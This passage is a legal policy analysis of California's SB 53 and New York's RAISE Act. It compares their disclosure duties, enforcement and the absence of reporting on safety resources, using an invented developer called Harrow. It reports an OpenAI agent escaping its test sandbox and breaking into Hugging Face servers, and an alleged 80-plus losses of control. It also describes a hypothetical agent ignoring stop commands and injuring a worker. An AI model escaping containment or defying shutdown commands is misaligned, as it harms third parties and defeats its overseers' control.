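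The audits dropped from the bill might also have mattered. An auditor assessing whether a developer complied with its own protocol could hardly have avoided asking who was carrying it out. But the audits would not have been required until 2030, and they would have assessed compliance rather than resources.

### The first year

The law's most public test so far concerns OpenAI, which published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. The company said it would assess each new model in four categories: cyber offense, chemical and other weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It would assign a risk tier from one to three in each category, with specific safeguards for each tier.

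In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the company had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI said it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older internal policy that it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explained how those practices met specific regulatory requirements.

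That defense may work for cyberattacks, where OpenAI published a rating for Astra under the older policy. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not cover. If the framework promises an assessment and a tier for each model, then releasing a model without them seems to violate the framework, and may also make the transparency report incomplete. At one violation per release, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million for all three. However, these reports are due only for frontier models, and OpenAI does not have to publish the operation counts that would show whether each of the three qualifies.

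The allegation concerns a promise that outsiders can check, since anyone could look for the tiers in OpenAI's documents and see that they were missing. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Forlini that it's "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", and that the law only makes companies follow through.

In July, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had escaped from an isolated testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The state concluded that the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for incident reporting, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). The reason is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which in most cases requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its developer, but the deception has to show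 materially increased catastrophic risk, and whether it did here is open to dispute.

The answer might have been different under the July 2025 text, whose definition included a loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property". A company that has to investigate and repair a break-in could reasonably claim such damage. Pho reports that Wiener, who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have chosen the earlier one.

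California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, missed signs that agents had escaped, and did not follow its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

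An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has published detailed reports and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

The available remedies seem to explain Bonta's choice of laws, though he may have had other reasons. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he calls risky, while SB 53's enforcement clause offers only a capped penalty. The figure of 80 came from an investigation. SB 53 would have required incident reports only for losses of control that met its definition. OpenAI's confidential summaries to OES may have covered some of the others, but the public can't read those summaries.

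By then OpenAI wanted a stronger law. It said in August that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

On 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development, wider incident reporting, and power to order an emergency shutdown. Newsom had already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. The recommendations would go well beyond the audits that legislators cut from SB 53 a year earlier.

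Official figures on SB 53's first year are not yet available. From 1 January 2027, OES must report annually to the legislature and the governor on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The reports will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, so they may show how many incidents developers reported but not which companies reported them.

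## What does New York's RAISE Act require, and how does it differ from SB 53?

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 and would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 mostly copies SB 53, but it requires more detailed frameworks and faster incident reports, sets higher penalties for repeat violations, and makes large developers register with the state and pay for the office that oversees them. Neither version requires a developer to report its safety budget, headcount or compute.

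### The bill that passed in June 2025

The June bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered companies based on how much they had spent on computing power. It defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million worth of compute to train. A large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Revenue didn't matter, so a well-funded start-up with no customers could have had to meet every requirement in the bill.

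Developers had to calculate the compute cost of "the final training run" at average cloud prices, but the bill did not define that phrase. Harrow, the invented company from earlier sections, trained its model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then added 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. At $4 a chip-hour, the original training would have cost about $89 million, and the two stages together about $122 million. The bill would have covered the model only if the reinforcement learning counted as part of the final run. Harrow would have calculated the cost itself and would not have had to report it to anyone.

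A smaller model also counted as a frontier model if it was trained by knowledge distillation from a frontier model and the compute for it cost more than $5 million. In knowledge distillation, a developer uses a large model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to write a safety and security protocol describing how it would reduce the risk of critical harm, protect its models from theft and misuse, and test for danger. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, caused in certain ways. The developer had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and, on request, show the state's Attorney General and homeland security division a fuller version with only the redactions that federal law required. It also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to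 repeat the tests, though it did not have to publish those records.

The protocol also had to "designate senior personnel to be responsible for ensuring compliance", but the company did not have to state how many people worked for them or how much they could spend. It could probably have designated someone by job title, and it could redact information to protect an employee's privacy.

The RAISE bill's main prohibition barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 has no equivalent. "Deploy" included using the model inside the company, except to develop it, to evaluate frontier models or to comply with the law. The prohibition would therefore still have applied if Harrow had kept a dangerous model in-house and used it to write software for the company's other products.

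The bill did not define "unreasonable risk." A court would presumably have weighed the danger against the developer's safeguards, and the Attorney General might have cited an undersized testing team as evidence that the safeguards were poor. Staffing figures could have become public this way, but only if the state had sued.

The bill also prohibited knowingly making false or materially misleading "statements or omissions" in or about the required documents. Suppose Harrow published a protocol describing elaborate biological testing while knowing that its four remaining testers could not carry it out. Leaving out the staff shortage might have been a misleading omission. That argument would have been much weaker if the protocol had promised little, because the omission would have misled readers less.

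Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident, and the definition was much wider than SB 53's. It included the theft of a model's weights, the critical failure of a safeguard, and a model acting on its own without a user's request. Nobody had to be hurt, but the event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. This definition might have covered the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, since the agent seems to have acted on its own and got past its controls. But people could have disputed whether the attack was evidence of a greater risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

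The maximum penalty was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something. SB 53 provides only for a capped penalty.

The Senate committee amended the bill twice before the version that passed, S6953-B. The two earlier prints may have contained duties that it lacks.

### What the amendment took out and put in

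Governor Hochul signed the chapter amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amendment, S8828, repealed the entire earlier article and replaced it with ten new sections (New York State Senate, 2026). The state's official online code lists the same ten headings in *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026).

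The amendment removed the ban on deploying models that pose an unreasonable risk, the duty to designate senior personnel, and the clause on injunctions. Developers no longer have to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and the state no longer has the right to see a fuller copy of the safety document. The amendment also cut the penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million. The rule on false statements no longer mentions omissions, although a statement that leaves out something important may still be misleading.

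But the amendment also added a report for each new model, regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and some duties for companies below the June bill's spending threshold. The final law also has a dedicated office with the power to write rules. Companies that worried mainly about being told not to release a model would prefer the amended law, though its extra paperwork might have led others to prefer the June bill.

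The change from compute costs to revenue affects companies differently. If cloud compute had cost $2 an hour when Harrow started training, its model would have cost about $61 million and fallen outside the June bill. Under the final law, Harrow is a large frontier developer at any compute price, because its model took more than 10^26 operations and the company earns $700 million a year. The final law requires less of the start-up with no customers, which now has to publish only the short report with each new model and report critical incidents.

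Unlike the June bill, the final law probably excludes most distilled models, because it counts the compute used for a model's original training and later modifications but does not mention compute used to train a separate teacher model. Suppose Harrow spends $6 million on compute to distill its model into a smaller one. At $4 an hour, that buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold. The June bill would have covered the smaller model, but the final law probably doesn't.

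### Where the final law differs from California's

New York uses California's list of ten framework subjects, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail how" it "handles" them, while SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" them. New York's wording is close to the "specific detail" that California's bill required in July 2025, before amendments removed the phrase. The Senate sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, also uses "in detail" in its short summary of the duty.

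The difference could matter in court, because New York's Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework without detail arguably isn't compliant. If Harrow writes that it "decides case by case whether to use outside testers", it has described an approach but hardly described in detail how it handles outside testing.

It is less clear whether "in detail" could ever require a staffing figure. The ninth subject is internal governance that ensures the company carries out its framework, and the Attorney General might argue that nobody can judge such governance without knowing how many people do the work. Harrow could reply that the law requires detail about how the company handles governance, which ten pages on committees, approvals and deadlines would provide. Harrow's reading seems more natural, because the law refers to practices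 without mentioning amounts.

A company with users in both states might publish one framework for both. That framework would have to meet New York's standard, which would make its promises more detailed. California could then enforce those promises, since SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own framework. Both states could also seek penalties for the same broken promise.

**Incident reports.** New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident, so the Hugging Face attack would have raised the same doubts there. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Suppose a Harrow agent running machinery in a customer's warehouse ignores commands to stop, and a worker is injured. At 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, Harrow's engineers see logs that give them good reason to believe they lost control of the model. Harrow must report to New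 York by 9 a.m. on Thursday and to California by 16 March.

Harrow can't safely wait until its investigation is finished to report an incident, because New York's 72-hour deadline can run from when a developer learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The state will therefore get the report sooner, but it may contain less information. Later updates are optional, as in California, so the state might never receive a fuller account.

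**Penalties.** California caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. New York has the same cap for a first violation but allows up to $3 million for each later one. If Harrow skips four tests that its framework promised and a court counts four violations, the maximum is $4 million in California and $10 million in New York (about 1.4% of Harrow's yearly revenue). The New York figure assumes that violations in a single lawsuit can count as "subsequent" to one another, which the law's text doesn't settle. If the court counts only one violation, the maximum is $1 million in either state.

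New York's office also has more control over the confidential summaries of risk from internal use. In California, a developer can depart from the three-month schedule by notifying OES, but in New York the office must agree. New York's office must also consider passing these summaries and incident reports to the Attorney General, who could then bring a case.

The public still can't expect to read the incident reports or the summaries. The law exempts the reports from New York's public records statute and seems meant to exempt the summaries as well. But the exemption refers to reports of internal risk assessments under section 1421, while the duty to send the summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, though someone requesting the records could argue otherwise.

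New York requires less than California on employee complaints. The amended act does not protect whistleblowers, require an anonymous internal channel or require developers to show employees' disclosures to the board. The Harrow tester, whose complaint about an understaffed team could reach the directors under SB 53, has no such route under the RAISE Act. Other New York laws may protect the tester. In September 2026 the Attorney General's office publicized a portal where technology workers can report dangerous and potentially illegal AI development (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

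### Who owns the developer, and who pays for the office

The RAISE Act's largest addition to what SB 53 requires is registration. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs.

The statement must contain:

- the developer's identity and every name it does business under;
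- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York;
- its significant owners;
- three contacts, in order of priority, the first of whom must answer inquiries from the state.

A private developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has held such a stake in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50% and the developer doesn't have to list past owners.

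Suppose Harrow is private. Its founder owns 40%, an investment fund owns 12%, and a chip supplier sold its 6% stake three years ago. The other shareholders each own less than 1%. Harrow must list the founder, the fund and the chip supplier. If Harrow then sells shares on a stock exchange and nobody owns half of it, the list will be empty.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the information changes materially. The office will publish a list of the companies that have filed, so the public can see which companies consider themselves large frontier developers, which is otherwise hard to establish. The law does not require the office to publish the statements. However, the act's public records exemption does not mention them, so a journalist might be able to obtain one by request unless another exemption applies.

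The information shows who controls a developer and whom to call in an emergency, but not how the company divides its money, people or chips. Harrow could move its entire safety team to product work without changing anything on this list. The statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", so the office could require more than the statute lists.

The fee covers the cost of administering the act. New York's Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, must divide the direct and indirect costs among large frontier developers in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify the basis for the shares. If the office costs $6 million a year and eight companies have registered (both figures are invented), equal shares would be $750,000 each. If the department instead divides the cost in proportion to revenue, and the eight companies earn a combined $140 billion,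 Harrow's share would be about $30,000.

To divide by revenue or training compute, the state would have to collect figures for whichever it used. The act does not otherwise list that financial or technical information, and the figures would not show what share of a company's resources goes to safety.

A developer that files nothing, files false information or doesn't pay faces a separate penalty. After notice and a hearing, the office can charge $1,000 for each day that a statement is missing or false, plus any assessment owed, without suing. A full year of these charges would cost Harrow $365,000, about 0.05% of its revenue. That is a weak deterrent by itself, but the act allows additional penalties. A missing statement seems to qualify as a failure to send a required document, for which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million.

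### Putting the law into effect

The act refers only to "an office" within the Department of Financial Services. The state has named it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake. Spangler reports that Gilman will oversee the law's rollout.

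Registration opened in November, about seven weeks before the 1 January deadline. DIGIT therefore had little time between hiring its first permanent employee and receiving its first filings. Because developers pay its costs, it may grow more easily than an agency that depends on the state budget.

DIGIT can adopt rules to carry out the act and can consider additional reporting duties. Some parts of the law, most obviously the basis for the fee, will be unclear until there are rules or forms. Companies writing their first New York framework would also want to know how much detail is enough, and DIGIT could give examples without changing the statute.

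A different part of the state government, the Attorney General's office, enforces the RAISE Act. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET), which will lead this work. Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, runs the unit. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), it will also help enforce laws on chatbots' responses to suicidal users, chatbot features that may harm children, and intimate images altered with AI. These problems produce identifiable victims far more often than catastrophic risk does, so they may take up much of the unit's time.

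The state is also building some capacity to test models itself. On 10 November, Hochul announced the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, based at Binghamton University, which will bring together more than 80 scientists to evaluate the most advanced models. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that Hochul said too much was at stake to rely on the companies' own assurances. The center can work with DIGIT at the state's request. However, the RAISE Act does not require developers to give the center's scientists access to unreleased models or tell them how much testing the companies have done. Unless developers cooperate, the scientists may be limited to publicly available models.

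DIGIT must publish its first annual report by 2028, a year after OES's first report in California. The report will contain anonymized and aggregated information about incidents, recommended changes to the act, and anything else that DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. DIGIT could include safety resources under that last item if it had any figures on them. But it would have to leave out anything that compromised a developer's trade secrets, and companies would probably claim that their staffing and compute figures are trade secrets.

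Both laws could still face federal opposition. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". New York copied much of SB 53, which weakens that complaint for these two laws, though the registration requirement and the 72-hour deadline are real differences.

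### The four texts compared

The table compares the main duties of the largest developers under the final text of SB 1047, SB 53 as enacted, and both forms of the RAISE Act. The last row covers only express duties, so it excludes figures that might emerge from a lawsuit or that a company might volunteer.

| Duty | SB 1047 as enrolled (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE as passed (June 2025) | RAISE as amended (March 2026) |
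|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Safety and security protocol, published with redactions | Framework on how the developer "approaches" ten subjects | Safety and security protocol, published with redactions; fuller copy for the state on request | Framework describing "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same ten subjects |
| Governance | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | Description of internal governance practices; employees' disclosures shared with directors quarterly | Senior personnel responsible for compliance | Description of internal governance practices |
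| Regular reporting | Yearly compliance statement | Report with each new model; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk | None beyond publishing and updating the protocol | Report with each new model; quarterly summaries of internal-use risk; disclosure statement every two years |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | None |
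| Safety budget, headcount or compute | None | None | None | None |

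## What do the required documents reveal about safety budgets, staff and compute?

Companies can publish more than the law requires, but the frameworks that three of the largest developers (Google, OpenAI and xAI) issued between April and June 2026 give no amount or share for safety spending, safety staff or safety compute. OpenAI's does list the officers involved. A company that volunteered a figure could face a penalty if the figure were false, and would be legally required to provide any resources it promised in its framework.

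### What the companies have published

The frameworks grew out of voluntary policies that AI companies began publishing in 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compared the policies of 12 companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and identified nine recurring elements. The nine include accountability, which all 12 policies cover in some form, but not resources.

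OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a corporate entity, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for complying with California's law. It lists the officers in a passage on who may propose changes to the document: the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer and the general counsel. The Safety Advisory Group and executive leadership may also propose changes, and material ones go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The framework comes closest to discussing resources in its security chapter, which mentions "a risk-based approach to allocate resources effectively".

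xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, names no officer or committee. In a framework dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) stated that the document complied with California's act. xAI (2026) replaced it on 30 June with a version whose governance section is two sentences long. Both sentences are almost word for word the same as two in the framework that OpenAI (2026) had published on 28 May. Whatever the two companies' safety teams look like, nobody could tell them apart from this text. Another sentence common to both documents refers to reviewing "the risk tiers for each systemic risk category", but xAI's framework doesn't set out any tiers.

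Elsewhere xAI mentions "risk owners", who have to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, but it doesn't give their number or seniority. The document's only reference to computational resources is about how few someone would need to copy a model's abilities.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers much of the same ground, although its overview does not present it as the document SB 53 requires. Google DeepMind writes that responsibilities are "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", but does not say who holds them. An unidentified "appropriate governance function" decides whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the governance section "thin", which seems fair because the section is only one paragraph long.

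Two other passages in Google's framework discuss resources. In one, Google acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's dangerous abilities than Google puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that its tests should be conservative. The other sets a danger threshold that an AI reaches if it can do the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. To apply that threshold, Google has to know roughly what such a team costs. The framework doesn't give that figure or the cost of a safety team.

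Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity and loss of control. Loss of control was not among the threats that METR listed for Meta's earlier policy in December 2025. Adding a third area presumably means more testing, but a list of risks doesn't show how many people do it. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, found that the frameworks of Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had become fuller but still had "weak teeth". Among other weaknesses, they sometimes didn't make clear who had the authority to make decisions.

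### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic keeps its legally required framework separate from its voluntary commitments. When it published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, it said the framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI, loss of control, protection of model weights and incident response. Its page of voluntary commitments also lists harmful manipulation. Neither description mentions staffing or spending, but a short description is weak evidence of what a legal document contains.

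Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closer to addressing safety resources. The version that took effect in April assigns a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee its implementation, "including the allocation of sufficient resources". None of the other companies' documents described here makes a particular person responsible for whether safety work has enough resources. But the policy doesn't define "sufficient", and its governance section gives no amounts.

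Anthropic also acknowledges that safety work can conflict with commercial priorities, which can make it hard to "prioritize and resource". It publishes a roadmap of safety goals partly to push such work forward, though the goals are "not hard commitments". One plan is to "resource and complete" ambitious security projects when AI can automate much of the company's research, but the policy sets no budget for them.

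Under the same policy, outside experts sometimes review lightly redacted versions of the company's risk reports. They are not allowed to publish proprietary details such as a model's cost or size, so they might have to keep any cost figure they saw confidential. Anthropic moved to version 3.4 of the policy in July and kept the same main headings.

| Company and document | Who is responsible | Closest statement on resources | Safety budget, headcount or compute |
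|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Five officers by title, an advisory group and a board committee | The security program allocates resources according to risk | None |
| xAI, Frontier AI Framework (June 2026) | Unnamed "risk owners" | The company makes "significant efforts" on loss of control | None |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | An unnamed "governance function" | Outsiders may put more effort into finding dangerous abilities than Google puts into assessing risk | None |
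| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.1 (April 2026, voluntary) | Responsible Scaling Officer, chief executive, board and trust | The officer oversees "the allocation of sufficient resources" | None in the governance section |

Test results mostly appear in system cards. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) expects a system or model card to count as SB 53's transparency report if it contains the required information. OpenAI writes a separate model report to meet the requirement and also publishes details in its system cards. Developers don't have to disclose outside evaluators' staff numbers, fees or chip-hours in any of these documents.

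### What a reader can work out about OpenAI

OpenAI's framework gives more detail about who does what than xAI's or Google's, so it is the best place to look for figures on safety headcount, budget and compute.

The journalist could start with the job titles. Safety Systems and Preparedness each have a head, which makes two people if different people hold the posts. OpenAI also claims to respond to security incidents around the clock (written as "27/7/365" in the document, evidently a misprint). A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes at least five people working 40 hours each, which brings the minimum to seven.

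Even the estimate of seven people is uncertain, because OpenAI might use contractors, an on-call rota or AI agents at night, and the responders may spend most of their time protecting customer data. The estimate also leaves out the teams that test models and investigate safety incidents, because OpenAI doesn't give the size of either. The document could have the same wording if the true headcount were 70 or 700.

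The journalist would not find spending figures either. OpenAI lists security audits and attempts by hired experts to break into its systems, but does not give their cost. It writes that it "may solicit" outside input on dangerous capabilities, so it could spend millions on this one year and nothing the next without contradicting the framework.

The document is more useful on the order in which OpenAI runs its tests. A covered model first goes through "scalable" evaluations, which measure proxies for dangerous abilities. To check those findings, OpenAI considers other evidence, including expert testing and outside evaluations that it calls "resource-intensive". The journalist can conclude that some tests require far more resources than others, but can't tell how often OpenAI runs the resource-intensive ones or how much compute they use. The framework also omits the compute used to monitor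 users after release, which may be large because it probably grows with the number of users.

OpenAI's framework reveals some priorities. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is in the "early stages" of working out how to assess harmful manipulation. Among weapons, it puts biological tests first, and it writes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A reader could reasonably guess that biological testing gets more staff and compute than nuclear testing, but the framework gives no basis for estimating how much more.

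Later versions of the documents also would not show whether the safety effort was growing. A careful reader might notice a change in the list of officers if OpenAI abolished the post of Head of Preparedness, but the list would still be accurate if the head's team shrank from 60 people to six.

European regulators may know more than the public does, because OpenAI's framework is also the public summary of a document it maintains under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that companies that signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, must give model evaluators adequate compute, staff and engineering support, and must resource their risk management teams appropriately. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days with a model before release. OpenAI's public summary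 gives no staff or compute figures to show how it meets these standards.

### How the laws could reach a voluntary claim

A company that volunteers a figure for its safety budget, staff or compute can become liable under SB 53 if it breaks a promise in its framework or makes a false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. The ban on such statements covers blog posts and interviews as well as frameworks.

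Anthropic's promise of "sufficient resources" is in its voluntary policy, so breaking it would not by itself violate SB 53 unless the company's compliance framework repeats it. If the promise were in the framework, the Attorney General could demand evidence that the officer had reviewed staffing and compute. Proving that the resources were insufficient would still be difficult, because the company itself would have judged what was sufficient.

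The ban on false statements could still apply to the voluntary policy. Suppose Harrow, the invented company from earlier sections, announces that its safety officer confirmed the biological weapons team has enough staff, when the officer had warned management that four people could not do the work. The announcement would be false wherever Harrow published it.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The industry's best-known promise of resources for safety predates both laws. In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, to the problem of keeping superintelligent AI under human control. It disbanded the team working on this in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. SB 53 can't apply to a pledge made in 2023, but we can ask whether it would apply if OpenAI had made the same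 pledge on 1 July 2026.

OpenAI's pledge covered only the compute it had already secured, so it was smaller than it sounded. If that compute came to 100 million chip-hours, OpenAI would have to give alignment research 20 million by July 2030. If it kept buying chips and used a billion chip-hours over the four years, those 20 million would be 2% of the total.

If the pledge were in the framework, OpenAI would have to keep it, but the Attorney General might have to wait until 2030 to prove a violation because the pledge sets no yearly minimum. If OpenAI had provided nothing by 2028, it could say it still had two years left. Disbanding the team would weaken that argument, though OpenAI could say that other teams would do the work. A promise of five million chip-hours a year would be much easier to enforce, because the state could check it after 12 months.

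OpenAI could also withdraw the pledge by publishing a changed framework and a justification, but the public would then at least know it had done so. Anthropic made a similar point about safety practices in general when it published its own framework, writing that under the law companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

If OpenAI broke the pledge without withdrawing it, the penalty would be small compared with the savings. At $2 a chip-hour, 20 million chip-hours cost $40 million. California could seek at most $1 million for a single violation, which is 2.5% of that cost. New York could also seek a penalty from 2027. Bad publicity might well worry the company more than either penalty.

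If OpenAI had made the pledge only in a blog post, SB 53 would not require the company to keep it, and the state would have to show that the post was false or misleading. Courts generally treat a broken promise as a false statement only if the speaker did not intend to keep it when making it. The important evidence would therefore be OpenAI's internal plans from the month of the announcement. The state would have a strong case if executives had already assigned all the chips to products, but probably no case if they had set chips aside for alignment and changed their minds a year later.

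OpenAI could also argue that the pledge fell outside the ban because it concerned superintelligent systems that did not yet exist, while the law covers risks from a developer's frontier models. The Attorney General could answer that the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which the research was meant to prevent. No court has decided such a question.

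A false claim about the past would be easier to prove, because the state would not need to establish what anyone had intended to do. Suppose OpenAI wrote in 2028, "Last year we used 20% of our compute for alignment," and its records showed 6%. In the Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out SB 53, Singer and colleagues call the law's approach "trust but verify," meaning that companies disclose evidence and government bodies check it. To check this claim, the state would need the logs that show which projects used which chips, and it would probably have to subpoena them.

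The case could depend on how alignment is defined. OpenAI might reach 20% by counting all the training that makes a model follow instructions, and 6% by counting only research into loss of control. If most readers assume the narrower meaning, the 20% figure could mislead them even though the company could defend the arithmetic.

### Good faith, and the temptation to publish nothing

SB 53 exempts a false statement only if it was made in good faith and was reasonable. If an engineer mislabeled some computing jobs and the company published the 20% figure after a sensible check, the exemption would probably protect it. If the chief executive sincerely believed the 20% figure but nobody had looked at the records, the statement might be in good faith but not reasonable. If executives had seen the 6% figure before publishing, the exemption would not apply.

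A cautious lawyer might still advise against giving any figure. The law firm ZwillGen warns developers that misleading statements or disclosures may now lead to civil liability. A company that leaves out its safety headcount avoids that risk and breaks no rule. The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI, over risk tiers the company had promised to assign, also shows that specific commitments are the easiest for critics to check.

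xAI's framework may be an example of this caution. In December 2025, METR described xAI's safety policy as one of only two that relied heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The June 2026 framework identifies no particular benchmark and sets no pass mark. The timing fits the theory that companies become vaguer once their frameworks are binding. However, xAI also rewrote its framework around the European code and became part of SpaceX in those months, and either could explain the change. The numbers it dropped concerned test results, so they are only indirect evidence about resource figures.

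Anthropic's behavior suggests the opposite. It published its 6% estimate in September 2026, more than eight months after SB 53 took effect. The estimate would be hard to attack as misleading because Anthropic also stated the period it covered and the exclusions, which lowered the figure.

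## Why do the laws leave out safety budgets, headcount and compute?

Nobody in the public record of SB 53 described here proposed a duty to report safety resources, so California's legislators do not seem to have rejected one, and nobody had to explain leaving it out. Any explanation therefore has to be partly inferred. Documents show that the bill turned existing industry practice into law and followed an expert group's list of subjects, and that legislators narrowed it to reduce opposition. They also show that businesses worried about trade secrets, though not about safety budgets in particular. The remaining explanations, that spending is a poor measure of risk and that safety work has no agreed definition, are inferences.

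### What the record contains

The fullest account of the debate is the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis *SB 53* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July. It lists the committee's amendments and quotes letters from supporters and opponents at length. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), covers the September version. Neither the committee nor any letter writer asks for a developer's safety budget, staff numbers or safety compute in either document, or argues against asking for them.

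Some of SB 53's supporters might well have been interested in disclosure of safety resources. They included the Midas Project, Redwood Research and the AI Futures Project, which has since proposed reserving a minimum share of compute for safety. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, did not mention resources either in its letter matching SB 53 to the expert group's recommendations one by one.

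The committee was also willing to add disclosures. Its July amendments would have made developers publish their danger thresholds, explain how their evidence supported their conclusions about risk, and say whether they could shut a model down. It could have added staffing to these requirements.

The record is incomplete because the committee shortened some of the September letters, and legislators and lobbyists also talk in private. New York's legislature may have had its own discussion, although the final RAISE Act took its ten framework subjects from California.

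The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) gives a budget and headcount for the state, not developers. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to review incident reports and enforce the law. (The job of receiving those reports later went to OES.) Legislators routinely see such figures before they vote on a bill, to help them judge whether an agency can do what the bill requires.

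### The bill turned existing practice into law

SB 53's July findings said that AI developers had already voluntarily committed to writing safety protocols and releasing risk assessment results. In their letter, the sponsors called the bill's demands "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". In September, Anthropic wrote to the committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. It cited its own scaling policy and system cards, and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches.

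Legislators who wanted to copy an established practice would not have found one for publishing safety budgets, headcount or compute. METR did not find resources among the common elements of company policies. Anthropic published its 6% estimate a year after SB 53 passed, and by the time the bill passed, OpenAI had disbanded the team that was meant to receive the 20% of compute it had pledged.

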